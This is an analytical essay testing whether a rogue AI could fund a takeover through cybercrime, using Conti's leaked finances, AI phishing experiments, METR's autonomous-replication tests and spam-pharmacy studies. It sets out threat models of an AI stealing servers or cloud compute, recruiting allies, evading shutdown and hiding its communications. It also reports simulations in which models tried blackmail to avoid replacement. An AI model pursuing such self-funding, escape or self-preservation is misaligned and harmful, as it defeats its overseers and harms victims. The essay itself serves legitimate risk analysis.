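# Human cybercriminals and a resource-seeking AI: what the comparison shows and where it fails

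## How cybercrime came to be used as evidence about AI takeover

Cybercrime is crime that people commit through computers and networks, such as fraud, theft from online accounts and ransomware (software that locks or steals a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment). AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future and humans cannot regain it. Writers on AI risk connect the two because a takeover requires resources. An AI system outside its developer's control would begin with no money, legal name or computers of its own, so anyone who thinks it dangerous has to explain how it would get them. A common answer is that it could turn to cybercrime, since people with little more than a laptop have made fortunes that way.

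The AI in this answer is a resource-seeking AI, meaning a system that acquires money, access or compute (the processing power, mainly on specialised chips, that an AI needs to run) for its own ends or for its task, without a human owner directing it to. Written out in steps, the inference goes like this:

1. People who started with little capital have earned large sums online by committing crimes.
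2. They did it with work that a person can do remotely, at a computer.
3. An AI of roughly human ability could do the same remote work.
4. So an AI that owned nothing could earn such sums.
5. Money buys compute, compute runs more copies of the AI, and the copies earn more money, so the AI could grow from nothing to something very large.

Some people have clearly grown rich through cybercrime, but the total amount of money available is harder to estimate, and the largest published figures deserve little trust. The security firm eSentire has put the cost of cybercrime above $3 trillion without publishing a method, and in 2015 the chief executive of the British insurer Lloyd's said it cost businesses up to $400 billion a year. Estimates based on something countable are lower. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted roughly $5 billion to $20 billion a year in illegal transactions.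 If about a third of cybercrime runs through cryptocurrency, which is a guess, the worldwide total is $15 billion to $60 billion. Scaling up British losses by Britain's share of the world economy gives about $30 billion, probably for crimes against consumers only. An unknown number of people share that money. The known fortunes also belong to the groups that succeeded, so they are evidence that such sums are possible but much weaker evidence about what a newcomer should expect.

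The argument depends more on the step from people to AI. A crime can be carried out entirely through remote work and still depend on things other than work, such as a name that a bank will accept or a home country that will not extradite.

### Many copies, or one very clever thief

A well-developed version of the argument does not require superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in almost every field. It starts from an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do, and it depends on how many copies of that AI could run at once. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it. Under assumptions that draw on "biological anchors", a forecast of how much computation human-level AI would need, training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and one copy uses 10^14 operations per second. The computation used for training would run one copy for 10^16 seconds,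 or about 300 million years, so the computers that trained the system could run about 300 million copies for a year. That is equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more hardware until they numbered in the billions. If they were hostile and worked together, as the argument assumes, they would threaten civilisation even if no single copy were cleverer than a skilled professional.

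Those 300 million copies run on the developer's machines, though. A variant of the argument covers an AI that starts with nothing. In it, humans are cautious and let AI use only a small part of the world's computers. A single AI breaks into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, recruits some human allies, makes money and has the allies rent more servers, until they are running a huge number of copies for it. Crime provides the first servers and perhaps little else. From outside, the later growth might look like a group of people renting servers for a trading business. The AI relies heavily on its human allies in this story, so it matters whether it could do without them.

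The most direct comparison with criminals appears in a discussion under *We will be around in 30 years*, a sceptical forum post. The post disputes the view, which it attributes to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, that within 10 to 20 years a single artificial general intelligence would kill everyone too fast for any response. A defender of that view argued that humans regularly steal cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars and carry out ransomware attacks, so a superintelligence would find such crimes far easier. It should also, the defender argued, be many orders of magnitude better than people at making money in any purely online business, from investment to gambling.

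The sceptic accepted that a machine might steal cryptocurrency, but questioned whether it could do so without alarming anyone, and how many steps would remain between having the money and having the means to kill people. The defender answered that discovery would not matter once the AI was too powerful or too widely spread for anyone to stop. That is a reasonable answer about the later stages, but it doesn't address the early period, when the AI is still small and discovery could lead to its being stopped. The claim that a superintelligence would find theft easier also assumes that human thieves are limited by skill, and extra skill would help less if something else limits them.

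### From an argument to a definition

In 2023 researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, turned the idea into something they could measure. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, defined "autonomous replication and adaptation". An AI has this capability to the extent that it can do four things on its own:

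- earn an income, whether from freelance jobs or from cybercrime;
- turn that income, or anything else it holds, into additional compute;
- install itself on new systems and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

The list deliberately omits escape from the developer, because someone might leak or steal a model's weights, the files of numbers that hold what it has learned. The AI would then already be outside the developer's systems.

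The researchers built four AI agents, which are AI models with tools that let them carry out many steps on their own, from versions of GPT-4 and Claude. They gave the agents twelve tasks that they judged easier than surviving in the wild, and the agents completed only the easiest. One of the hard tasks was phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain someone's login details, with a student who had consented to be the target. The agent researched a different person with the same name and based its message on what it found. Agents also often failed to open accounts with services such as email providers, and for most of the tasks the researchers supplied the accounts in advance. These results no longer show what AI agents can do, since the models are long out of date, and Kinniment and colleagues themselves warned that their tests could not rule out the capability in the next generation.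 Their definition of the capability, which put crime and the purchase of compute into one loop, has lasted better.

People disagree about how much skill an AI would need to meet the definition. One view is that most people could buy compute, so the truly worrying scenarios, which involve expert hacking, require far more skill than the definition does. Another is that an AI would need to be at least a decent software engineer to keep itself running.

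In March 2026 policy researchers defined a more demanding category, the highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, or HACCA. Such an agent plans and carries out attacks on well-defended networks over weeks or months without continuous human oversight. It also sustains the operation by setting up infrastructure, coordinating its copies, acquiring money and compute, avoiding shutdown and adapting. To qualify, it must match an operation in which ten experienced hackers spend several months and up to $1 million, a level taken from a scale by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Those are roughly the resources a strong criminal group can put into one target.

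A HACCA might serve a state or a gang as a tool. It becomes a resource-seeking AI only if its operators lose control of it, or if it diverts part of its takings without their knowledge. The researchers did not expect early systems to survive on their own for long. They did set out what would separate such agents from human operators and ordinary malware:

| Attribute | Difference from human operators and conventional malware |
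| --- | --- |
| Strategic autonomy | Works out its own tactics from a broad objective, and can carry on when it loses contact with whoever directs it |
| Machine speed | Decides and coordinates in microseconds, where people need seconds or minutes |
| Mass parallelisation | Does the work of hundreds or thousands of staff, against 50 to 100 in well-resourced groups such as Conti, provided that the copies can coordinate |
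| No biological limits | Works day and night, and offers the police no body to arrest |
| Wider range of signals | Reads and produces signals that people cannot, and could hide its communications in them |
| Malleable identity and state | Copies itself, restores itself from a saved version, and passes what one copy learns to all the others |

Every row describes an advantage in doing the work or surviving interference. No row includes a legal name or a bank account, and the "malleable identity" in the last row refers to software and memory, not to an identity a bank would accept. The same researchers regarded money laundering as the key operational constraint on raising funds through crime, so an AI with all six attributes could still have trouble spending what it stole.

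### Five stages and the narrowest one

A crime for profit usually runs through five stages. The criminals find targets. They gain access to a system, or win a person's trust. They obtain payment. Then comes cash-out, which means turning stolen funds or data into money that they can spend without anyone seizing it, and after that they spend it. Each stage has a capacity, for instance the number of victims that it can handle in a week, and the whole operation gets through no more than the narrowest stage allows:

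output = min(targets, access, payment, cash-out, spending)

The narrowest stage is the binding constraint. Expanding any other stage adds nothing.

A hypothetical fraud ring can write to 100,000 people a week, win the trust of 500 and persuade 200 to pay. It collects the money through money mules, people who receive and forward criminal funds through accounts in their own names, knowingly or not. Its mules can handle only 30 payments a week, so the ring completes 30 frauds a week. An AI that wrote to a hundred million people a week but used the same mules would also complete 30.

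AI has clearly begun to make the early stages of cybercrime easier to scale. In one experiment, language-model agents ran personalised phishing campaigns that worked as well as those of human experts at about a thirtieth of the cost. Cash-out has not become cheaper in the same way. Mules can launder the proceeds of small thefts, up to roughly $50,000 a victim, but larger sums may require layers of shell companies with their own accounts. Banks in the United States must check the identity of any "person" who opens an account, and the legal definition of "person" excludes AI agents. Cryptocurrency makes cash-out less difficult because software can create a wallet without anybody's name, though investigators have become good at tracing the transactions.

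People also disagree about whether a rogue AI could spend the proceeds of its crimes on compute. One side argues that the crimes would be hard to stop but the payments fairly easy to stop, and that an AI becomes more visible as it runs more copies. The other side responds that many chips around the world are untracked, that some sellers ask few questions, and that hacker networks have survived determined efforts to eliminate them. One participant reported renting three servers the week before, each with eight high-end AI chips, without any identity check. That side's main proponent still declined to claim that rogue AIs could obtain even 5 per cent of the world's chips. The three rented servers are good evidence that an AI could start acquiring compute, but poor evidence about whether it could rent ten thousand, because purchases on that scale draw attention that small ones escape.

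An AI could skip some of these stages by using a company's stolen login to run on that company's cloud account. It would then get compute directly, without having to collect a payment or cash out. The main difficulty would become keeping access, because the cloud provider can cut off the account as soon as it notices, whereas a thief who steals money can hold on to it while looking for the next victim.

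The binding constraint also decides what becomes of the last step of the inference, the one about growth. Suppose that each copy of an AI can bring in e dollars a month and costs r dollars a month to run, with e larger than r. While cash-out keeps pace, n copies leave a surplus of n × (e − r), which pays for more copies. If cash-out cannot handle more than K dollars a month, income stops at K while the running costs go on rising with n, and growth ends when

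n = K / r

If the AI can cash out at most $1 million a month and each copy costs $2,000 a month to run (these figures are also invented), it can pay for only 500 copies, however well it hacks. To run more, it has to lower the cost of each copy, find income that doesn't need laundering, or increase the amount it can cash out.

The formula also allows a rough check on the argument from numbers. To keep 300 million copies running at only $100 a month each, an AI would have to cash out $30 billion a month, or $360 billion a year. The modest estimates for all global cybercrime were $15 billion to $60 billion a year. So an AI could not support that many copies on cybercrime at its present scale. It would need lawful income, much cheaper compute, or a way to make far more money from crime than people ever have.

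### What a record can bound

Whether an AI could make crime that much larger depends on how one interprets the record of what cybercriminal groups have earned and done. Some people treat it as a lower bound, reasoning that an AI could do at least as much as humans have. Others think an AI could not exceed what humans have done, and so treat the record as an upper bound.

A family picks apples from an old tree, and its best harvest is 60 kilograms. A newcomer who can do everything the family does should pick at least that much, so the record is a lower bound for that newcomer. If the tree bears only 60 kilograms, the record is an upper bound for everyone. A newcomer who brings a long ladder but no basket might pick more or less than the record, and the record alone isn't enough to predict which.

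The forum argument treats what cybercriminals have done as a lower bound on what an AI could do, so it holds only if the AI has everything the criminals had. Of the several differences between them that affect this condition, some at first seem to support it and others to undermine it.

An AI has an advantage over criminal groups in labour, because they have to find, pay and keep skilled people, while an AI with compute can copy itself. If a shortage of staff was what limited the highest-earning groups, an AI should do better than they did.

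An AI is at a disadvantage to human criminals when it needs a human identity. Criminals have their own names and faces and know others who will lend theirs, while an AI must borrow or forge each one. An AI also lacks legal personhood, the status that lets a human or a company own property, make contracts and sue. A thief who buys a house with laundered money appears in the register as its owner. An AI can control a cryptocurrency wallet, but for anything that requires a legal owner, it needs a human or a company to fill that role.

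An AI seems to have an advantage in how it could use stolen money. Human cybercriminals spend it on living well or hand it to the state that employs them. An AI could spend nearly all of it on compute and grow faster on the same income, as long as it found sellers.

It is harder to say whether an AI would be more or less averse to detection than human criminals. Fear of prison makes human criminals hold back, and an AI cannot go to prison. It might treat accounts and servers as expendable and accept that investigators will find many of them, so it might commit bolder crimes on a larger scale. But an AI that loses every copy cannot return, as a criminal can after serving a sentence, so an AI with few copies would have reason to be more cautious than a human gang.

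The conduct of AI agents themselves is the most direct evidence, because it requires no comparison with humans. In simulated scenarios that the AI developer Anthropic staged, almost all of the models it tested attempted to blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. This seems to give the inference only limited support, because the experimenters had set up the threat and the opportunity, and a single attempt to avoid replacement is very different from months of patient work to build up funds.

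## Conti: how far staff limited a ransomware business

Conti was a Russian ransomware group that attacked companies, hospitals and public bodies from 2020 until mid-2022. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the group declared its support for the Russian government. Two days later an anonymous Twitter account began to release Conti's internal chat messages, which is why outsiders know far more about it than about most criminal employers. Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023), in *Money Over Morals*, analysed 168,624 of the messages, written between June 2020 and February 2022. They judged the logs genuine, partly because the Bitcoin addresses in them fit payments that were already public.

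The messages provide a test of the labour step in the takeover argument, because they contain evidence on whether a shortage of workers held Conti back.

Conti used a model called ransomware-as-a-service. In this model, a core group writes the malicious software, maintains the servers and handles the payments. Affiliates, who are outside partners, break into victims' networks, run the software there and receive part of the ransom. An account of Conti's labour therefore has to include both the employees on its payroll and the affiliates paid on commission.

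### A firm with a personnel department

The core group had physical offices and departments like those of a small software company. Brian Krebs's news site, Krebs on Security (2022), lists coders, testers, administrators, hackers and reverse engineers (who take software apart to see how it works), each department with its own budget and managers. Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech* (2022) adds a personnel department, negotiators, and researchers who looked up a victim's revenue so that the demand would be high but payable.

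Conti's size is uncertain. On 18 July 2021 a manager with the alias Mango counted 62 employees, and by 30 July he reported 87 on the payroll. The group's leader, Stern, had asked for 100 more coders in May. The chat server held 463 usernames. Patrick reports in *Conti leaks* that criminologists at Deakin University in Australia put the membership at about 450 and could work out the jobs of 104. The larger numbers probably include affiliates, people who had left and people with more than one alias.

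Conti found it hard to hire. Its recruiters bought software that gave them unauthorised access to the CVs on a Russian job site, then complained that most of the candidates were unsuitable. They removed the names from CVs before passing them to managers, so that the managers would not know who their recruits were. Anyone who brought in a coder earned a bonus equal to the coder's second salary payment if the coder stayed for more than a month.

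Some of the people Conti hired did not know what the company did. A manager told one applicant that it made software for testing clients' security. When a programmer who had probably built part of Trickbot, a program that Conti used to get into victims' computers, asked what his work was for, his manager said it was a system for analysing advertisements. According to Stern, a coder usually worked on one module without seeing the whole, eventually realised what it belonged to, and was then offered a raise. He said most stayed. Threatpost, which interviewed the security firm BreachQuest about the logs, reported high turnover among staff who discovered the truth. Neither account includes figures, and Stern had a reason to make his method sound successful.

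The sources also disagree about pay. Krebs on Security found that most employees received $1,000 to $2,000 a month. Dark Reading's *What the Conti Ransomware Group Data Leak Tells Us* gives middle managers an average of $80,000 a year, and Patrick gives $10,000 to $20,000 a month as typical for new staff. The lowest estimate fits best with a budget Mango sent to Stern, which works out at about $1,800 a month per person. Good coders could earn $5,000 to $10,000, but the group's advertisements offered $2,000, and Mango complained that forum users accused the group of recruiting "galley slaves".

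The work was dull. One team repeated the same tests about every four hours, whenever a common antivirus program updated. Managers fined coders who underperformed and used the fines to pay the employee of the month. Staff complained of working for days without a break, and rival groups approached the best workers.

Managers also had trouble controlling the people they did have. One of the main developers rebuked a man, probably an affiliate, for attacking a sports clinic, because the group had a rule against attacking health care providers. The man replied that the clinic had no resuscitation unit and was insured. Conti itself had attacked Ireland's national health service. In August 2021 an angry affiliate published the group's training materials.

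Some of Conti's losses came from inattention. Several times a week, someone wrote to ask for money to pay overdue bills. In September 2020 an employee forgot to renew a domain, and the group probably lost control of the infected computers that depended on it, any of which might have led to a ransom. Another time, the fund for servers and software licences was $1,240 short. Mango complained in August 2021 that victims sometimes waited half a day for a reply, which made the affiliates nervous. An AI agent with no hacking skill would have prevented much of this by paying bills and answering messages on time.

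Everyone spent a good deal of time keeping the organisation together. Ruellan, Paquet-Clouston and Garcia (2023), in *Conti Inc*, used machine learning to sort the messages by subject. They found five main subjects, including business, management and customer service, and classed 96 per cent of the members as all-rounders, whose conversations ranged across subjects, and only 4 per cent as specialists. Paternoster, Nazzari and colleagues (2025), in *Inside the leak*, mapped who wrote to whom. According to the summary of their results by Phipps and Nurse (2026), in *Inside ransomware groups*, Conti had the division of labour of an ordinary large business, but its senior managers dealt more closely with ordinary members than the heads of traditional criminal groups do. Sadewo, Bright and colleagues, in *Managing Conti*, study a problem that lawful firms don't have. Criminal managers must balance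 coordination against concealment, because every message that helps members work together is also evidence against them.

### Wages against ransoms

Mango's budget covered five teams:

| Team | People | Monthly salaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 |
| New team | 3 | $4,000 |
| Reverse engineering | 16 | $23,347 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 |
| Intelligence on targets | 4 | $9,000 |
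| Total | 81 | $146,294 |

The salaries of the 81 people came to about $1.76 million a year. Chainalysis estimated that Conti extorted at least $180 million from its victims in 2021, according to The Record, so these salaries were about 1 per cent of the ransoms. The largest single payment that Gray and colleagues traced, $9.5 million to Conti or its predecessor Ryuk in March 2020, would have paid all 81 for more than five years.

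One per cent is probably too low, since Mango ran only part of the organisation. BreachQuest counted about $6 million in spending on salaries, bonuses, tools and services over 13 months. That is about $5.5 million a year, or 3 per cent of $180 million. Gray and colleagues labelled the Bitcoin addresses in the chat by purpose and found that those used for salaries had received $21.9 million. They could identify only $77.9 million of income for Conti, and salaries are 28 per cent of that.

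The 28 per cent figure is almost certainly too high. Gray and colleagues say their income data is incomplete, and an address that a member gave for salary may also have received that member's share of ransoms. Patrick gives an estimate of $250 million to $300 million for Conti's lifetime revenue, and the $21.9 million is between 7 and 9 per cent of that.

These percentages determine what free labour would be worth to a group that attacked the same victims and collected the same ransoms. If labour takes a share w of revenue and the other costs are small, making it free raises profit by

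w / (1 − w)

The answer also depends on whose revenue is counted, because the $180 million includes the affiliates' share. Gray and colleagues found that money from 17 of 32 known ransom addresses went directly to two wallets in an exact proportion. The group kept between 5 and 40 per cent, most often 20. Phipps and Nurse report instead that Conti paid its affiliates a set wage. The transactions are stronger evidence, but they show a split in only about half of the cases, so Conti may have used both arrangements. If it kept 20 per cent of the $180 million, its own revenue in 2021 was $36 million.

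| Labour cost | Revenue | Share | Rise in profit if labour were free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mango's teams, $1.76 million a year | $180 million, all ransoms in 2021 | 1% | 1% |
| BreachQuest's total, $5.5 million a year (includes tools) | $180 million | 3% | 3% |
| Salary addresses, $21.9 million | $250–300 million, whole life of the group | 7–9% | 8–10% |
| BreachQuest's total, $5.5 million a year | $36 million, if the group kept a fifth | 15% | 18% |
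| Salary addresses, $21.9 million | $77.9 million, income traced | 28% | 39% |

Even the last row, which uses the least complete income figure, shows less than a doubling. So an AI that did the work of Conti's employees for free, at the same volume, would be little richer than Conti. The takeover argument requires growth by factors of thousands, which wage savings can't provide.

Affiliates kept 80 per cent of each ransom in the LockBit group and up to 90 per cent in the BlackCat group, according to Phipps and Nurse. Those shares were worth far more than a coder's $2,000 a month, which suggests that people who could get into a large company and carry an attack through were much scarcer than people who could write or test code. If Conti kept a fifth, an AI able to do both the affiliates' and the employees' work could have taken up to five times as much as the core group did from the same victims.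 That is an upper limit, because the affiliates' share also compensates them for the risk of arrest and may have to cover the brokers who sell access to company networks, who took 20 to 30 per cent of a ransom according to Dark Reading. The total taken from victims would still be $180 million. To earn more than that, an AI would have to attack more victims, obtain larger ransoms, or persuade more victims to pay.

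### Whether more workers would have meant more ransoms

Conti's own conduct is some evidence that hiring more coders would not reliably have brought in more ransoms. A coder at $2,000 a month cost $24,000 a year, and Conti's ransoms often ran to hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. If each additional coder had reliably brought in even one extra ransom a year, the leaders should have hired several hundred and offered far more than $2,000 to get them. They did want to expand, as Stern's request for 100 coders shows, but they kept offering low wages and tolerated high turnover.

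Perhaps Conti's managers were simply bad at their jobs. The unpaid bills support that explanation, as does Krebs on Security's judgement that the group was highly effective but remarkably inefficient. Conti also probably lacked people who were both capable and safe to employ, and such people are hard to find by advertising a higher wage. A criminal employer has to hide its purpose from applicants and keep the applicants hidden from its managers. Several times, Conti dismissed many employees at once as a precaution after a breach of its own security.

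An AI that staffed an operation with its own copies would avoid most of these problems, provided the copies shared its aims. It wouldn't have to deceive them about the work, and they would be unlikely to publish the chat logs over a war. Avoiding these problems would probably help it much more than saving on wages.

But loyal staff would not have helped Conti once victims stopped paying. The leaked messages indicated links between Conti and the FSB, the Russian security service, which is under sanctions. Chainalysis reports that many victims and the firms advising them then decided paying Conti was too risky. The group announced its closure in May 2022. Its members split into smaller groups and kept working, and affiliates moved to other ransomware brands whose victims were more willing to pay.

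So Conti closed while it still had most of its skilled people. Of the five stages, payment had become the one that limited the business, and more coders would not have changed the victims' view of the legal risk. Payment also already relied on few sources. More than 90 per cent of the ransoms that Gray and colleagues identified came through the American exchange Gemini and one unidentified cluster of addresses.

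An AI in the ransomware business would face the same constraint. A victim pays because it expects to get its data back and have no trouble with the law afterwards. A new group has no reputation for returning data, and victims might trust a group even less if it announced that it was an AI. The AI could hide behind a new brand, as Conti's members did, but it would then depend on victims believing they were dealing with ordinary criminals.

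### AI workers with human owners

When human criminals or spies use AI agents, the humans still provide the names, accounts and money, and only the labour changes. These cases therefore help separate the value of cheap labour from the value of what an AI would lack.

The most complete measurement of this kind is a 2024 experiment, now of mainly historical interest because its models are several generations old. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested spear phishing, which is phishing with a message tailored to one person. They recruited 101 people through flyers and university mailing lists, offered each a $5 gift card, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. The participants learned only afterwards that the emails were imitation phishing and that the researchers had recorded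 who clicked a link.

Each of the four groups had about 25 randomly assigned participants. One group received an ordinary scam email. Another received an email that human experts wrote using research on persuasion. For the other two groups, an AI tool using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched the web for information about each participant, compiled a profile and wrote a personalized email. In one of these two groups, a person could correct the profile or the text before the email went out.

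| Email | Recipients who clicked |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary scam email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI alone | 54% |
| Written by AI, checked by a person | 56% |

The tool found accurate and useful information about 88 per cent of its targets and confused 4 per cent with somebody else. The researchers did the same work by hand for four targets, which took about 34 minutes per target. The tool needed no human time and cost about four cents an email.

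With 25 people in a group, each person is worth four percentage points, so the experiment cannot distinguish 54 from 56 per cent. It does show that both kinds of AI email did far better than the ordinary scam. The participants had told the researchers where they studied and in what field, which made them easier to find than strangers. An attacker also has much left to do between a click and a theft. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), a later study, asked volunteers how suspicious they found AI-written and real phishing emails, because testing such emails directly on their targets raises serious ethical problems. It therefore doesn't show how often a click leads to a theft either.

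Heiding and colleagues estimated the money with a simple model. The expected revenue from one email is

m × p × q

where m is the sum that a successful fraud brings in, p the chance that the recipient clicks, and q the chance that a click leads to payment. They took $136 for m from industry estimates. Nobody had a credible figure for q, so they borrowed the rates at which visitors to lawful websites become customers: 0.6 per cent at the low end, 2.35 per cent in the middle and 7.9 per cent at the high end.

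With the middle value, an email from a human expert earns about $1.73. In the model, the expert spends half an hour on it, which costs $2.74 at the average Russian wage, so the expert loses money. An AI email earns about $1.72 and costs about 14 cents. Five of those cents pay for the AI and the internet domain that sends the email, and nine pay for a minute of human time, which the model includes although the tool can run without it. The AI email would break even if only about one click in 520 led to a payment. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, because in the experiment they wrote one email and sent it to all 25 people in their group. Heiding and colleagues also point out that they left out the time needed to turn a click into money, so all their profit estimates are probably too high.

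Even so, the model shows a contrast with Conti, whose labour costs were a small part of its revenue. In personalised phishing for small sums, labour can cost more than the crime brings in. Cheap labour barely alters the profits of a crime that already pays very well, but it can make one that used to lose money worth committing. The criminal's income then depends on how many people he can target. The researchers estimate that building the tool would cost about $16,000 in programmers' time. To earn that back, a criminal would have to target about 54,000 people with the low value for q, or about 2,900 with the high value.

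AI has since taken over a larger share of the work in more difficult operations. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes was probably sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic estimated that AI agents carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work on their own. The group targeted about 30 organisations around the world, not all of which were necessarily breached.

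The percentages set a limit on how much such a group could expand with the same people. If humans still do a share h of the work and the AI does the rest instantly, output can rise by a factor of at most

1 / h

If humans still do 20 per cent of the work, output can rise to at most five times its old level, and if they do 10 per cent, to ten times. These limits are rough because Anthropic's estimate covers only the share of tactical operations, and human decisions may take more time than their share suggests. An AI without human owners would escape this limit because nobody would have to approve its steps, but it would also have to do the humans' other work, such as choosing targets and paying for accounts. GTG-1002 doesn't help answer the question of income, because state spies have a budget and don't need their victims to pay.

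### What an AI worker has to earn

For an AI without an owner, labour has a price, and it has to pay that price itself. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the condition for a self-funding agent as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The left side is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a month. The right side is the sum of its costs over the same period: inference (the computation the model performs when it works), outside tools and services, hosting and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts.

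Prices for inference vary widely. At the cheap end, Qu and colleagues cite a model called MiniMax M2.5, which in some configurations costs about a dollar an hour to run. An agent that worked all day and night on such a model might have the following monthly bill, in which every figure except the first is invented:

| Cost | Dollars a month |
| --- | --- |
| Inference, 720 hours at $1 | 720 |
| Tools and services | 100 |
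| Hosting and storage | 60 |
| Transaction fees | 20 |
| Failed attempts | 300 |
| Total | 1,200 |

The agent has to bring in $40 a day to stay in operation, or about $1.70 an hour, against roughly $10 an hour for a Conti employee on a normal working week. Replacing all 81 people on Mango's list with such agents would have saved Conti about $590,000 a year, a third of 1 per cent of the $180 million its victims paid in 2021. If the agents needed a model ten times as expensive and every other cost rose in proportion, they would cost $11.7 million a year. An established ransomware business could afford even that, since it is 6.5 per cent of the 2021 payments, or about a third of the $36 million the group would have had if it kept a fifth of them.

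A newcomer is in a much weaker position. Qu and colleagues describe an AI agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At that rate it would earn about $870 a month, which is less than the bill above. They found limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long. In the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance work, the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of projects to a professional standard. That result is from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so it is a poor guide to what an agent could earn now.

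Failed attempts raise the cost of each success. If an attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability s, each success costs c / s on average. At $4 per attempt, a success costs $8 when half of the attempts succeed and $160 when 2.5 per cent do. Improving an agent's reliability can therefore lower its cost per success more than a fall in the price of inference.

Because the condition concerns averages, a small operation can meet it and still run out of money. Suppose that an agent has a 5 per cent chance each month of obtaining a $60,000 ransom and otherwise earns nothing. Its expected revenue is $3,000 a month, well above its running costs of $1,200. Yet it has a 0.95^12, or 54 per cent, chance of going a whole year without a payment, by which time it has run up $14,400 in bills. A human criminal can get through such a year by living with relatives or taking an ordinary job, but an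 agent that cannot pay for its server stops running. It would need savings, a steadier source of income, or stolen compute, which removes most of the bill until the theft is noticed.

### A workforce of identical copies

Once an AI could cover its own costs, its copies would have advantages over Conti's staff. Conti scheduled its employees so that somebody was always available to handle technical trouble or a victim's reply, and its hackers were on call over the New Year holiday. Agents work through the night without special scheduling. When an experienced employee left, Conti had to find and train another, whereas a new copy starts with everything the original knew and can share what it learns with the others. Two dozen agents working day and night would put in more hours than Mango's 81 people.

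The same similarity makes their mistakes more dangerous. Suppose an AI runs 100 copies, and each has a 3 per cent chance in any month of making an error that gets it shut down. If the errors are independent, the AI loses about three copies a month and replaces them. If all the copies make the same error together, the average loss is still three copies a month, but the AI has a 3 per cent chance each month of losing all 100. Over a year, the chance of losing every copy at once is 1 − 0.97^12, or about 31 per cent.

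Real copies would fall somewhere between these cases, since they would work on different tasks and see different information. They would still tend to share blind spots. If a bank or security company learned to recognise one copy, it might recognise them all, and mistaken lessons would spread between copies as easily as useful ones. Conti's employees were unreliable in many different ways, so they were less likely to all fail at once for the same reason. An AI could get similar variety by running several different models, but it would lose some of the shared learning and have less assurance that its workers would all pursue the same goals.

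The copies would also spend part of their work on coordination. The number of possible pairs rises from 3,240 among 81 workers to 499,500 among 1,000. Organisations therefore limit who consults whom, and Conti did this with team leaders and managers. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge, so they have less to explain to each other, but they know different things once they have worked on different victims. Each message between them takes inference to write and to read. They would also have the same difficulty keeping their coordination secret as Conti's managers, who ran much of the organisation through one chat server whose leaked logs exposed the whole group.

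## Spam pharmacies: where criminals need real names and banks

Spam pharmacies are illegal online shops that sell medicines and find customers through unsolicited email. Between 2008 and 2012, researchers traced the trade from the sending of the emails to the banks that received the money, making it one of the best-measured criminal businesses. Conti needed skilled people to break into each company it attacked, whereas a spam pharmacy could reach hundreds of millions of people with automated software. An AI with many copies would also reach people easily, so the spam trade can help show what else limits a criminal business.

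As in ransomware, the participants divided the work. Affiliates sent the spam and earned a commission, typically 30 to 50 per cent of each sale. An organisation called an affiliate programme designed the shops, took the payments and arranged for suppliers to post the goods.

### One sale in twelve million emails

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured how many people try to buy from spam. It would have been illegal and unethical for the researchers to send spam themselves, so they joined Storm, an existing botnet (a network of computers that criminals control without the owners' knowledge). Some machines in Storm sent the emails, and others, called proxies, passed instructions to them. The researchers ran eight proxies and altered the instructions that went through them, so that the links in the emails led to harmless copies of the criminals' websites. Nobody received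 any extra spam. The copy of the pharmacy let visitors fill a shopping basket but showed an error message when they tried to pay, so a "sale" in this study is an attempt to buy.

| Stage of the pharmacy campaign, 26 days in 2008 | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Emails that Storm tried to send | 347,590,389 |
| Emails that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 |
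| Attempts to buy | 28 |

That is one sale for every 12.4 million emails. The 28 shopping baskets were worth $2,731.88, or about $100 a day. The researchers estimated that their proxies handled 1.5 per cent of the botnet, so the whole campaign might have brought in about $7,000 a day, and up to $3.5 million a year if it ran without a break. With only 28 sales, chance could have moved these figures by a third in either direction. Kanich and colleagues also warned strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns.

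Even so, the campaign could make a profit only if each email cost very little to send. Criminals who sent spam for hire charged a little under $80 per million messages, so hiring them would have cost more than $25,000, about ten times the campaign's sales. The researchers therefore suspected that Storm's owners were advertising the pharmacy themselves, using computers they had already infected, which would make another million emails almost free. They could also add computers cheaply, because Storm's other emails tricked people into installing its software. The researchers estimated that these emails could bring in 3,500 to 8,500 new machines a day.

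### Three banks

To take card payments, a shop needs a merchant account at a bank that belongs to a network such as Visa or Mastercard. If customers demand their money back and the shop has disappeared, that bank has to pay, so most banks are careful about which shops they accept.

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues wanted to find out which banks accepted spammers as customers. They collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the sites, and sorted those selling medicines, counterfeit luxury goods or software into 45 affiliate programmes. They then attempted 120 purchases, of which 76 were authorised and 56 went through to final payment. All but seven of the paid orders arrived. Their card issuer told them which bank had handled each transaction.

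Only 13 banks handled payments for the 76 authorised purchases. Three of them, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, served over 95 per cent of the goods that the spam advertised. The researchers weighted each programme by the volume of its spam, so this percentage measures advertising, not sales. It also assumes that all the sites in a programme used the same bank, which the test purchases supported with two exceptions.

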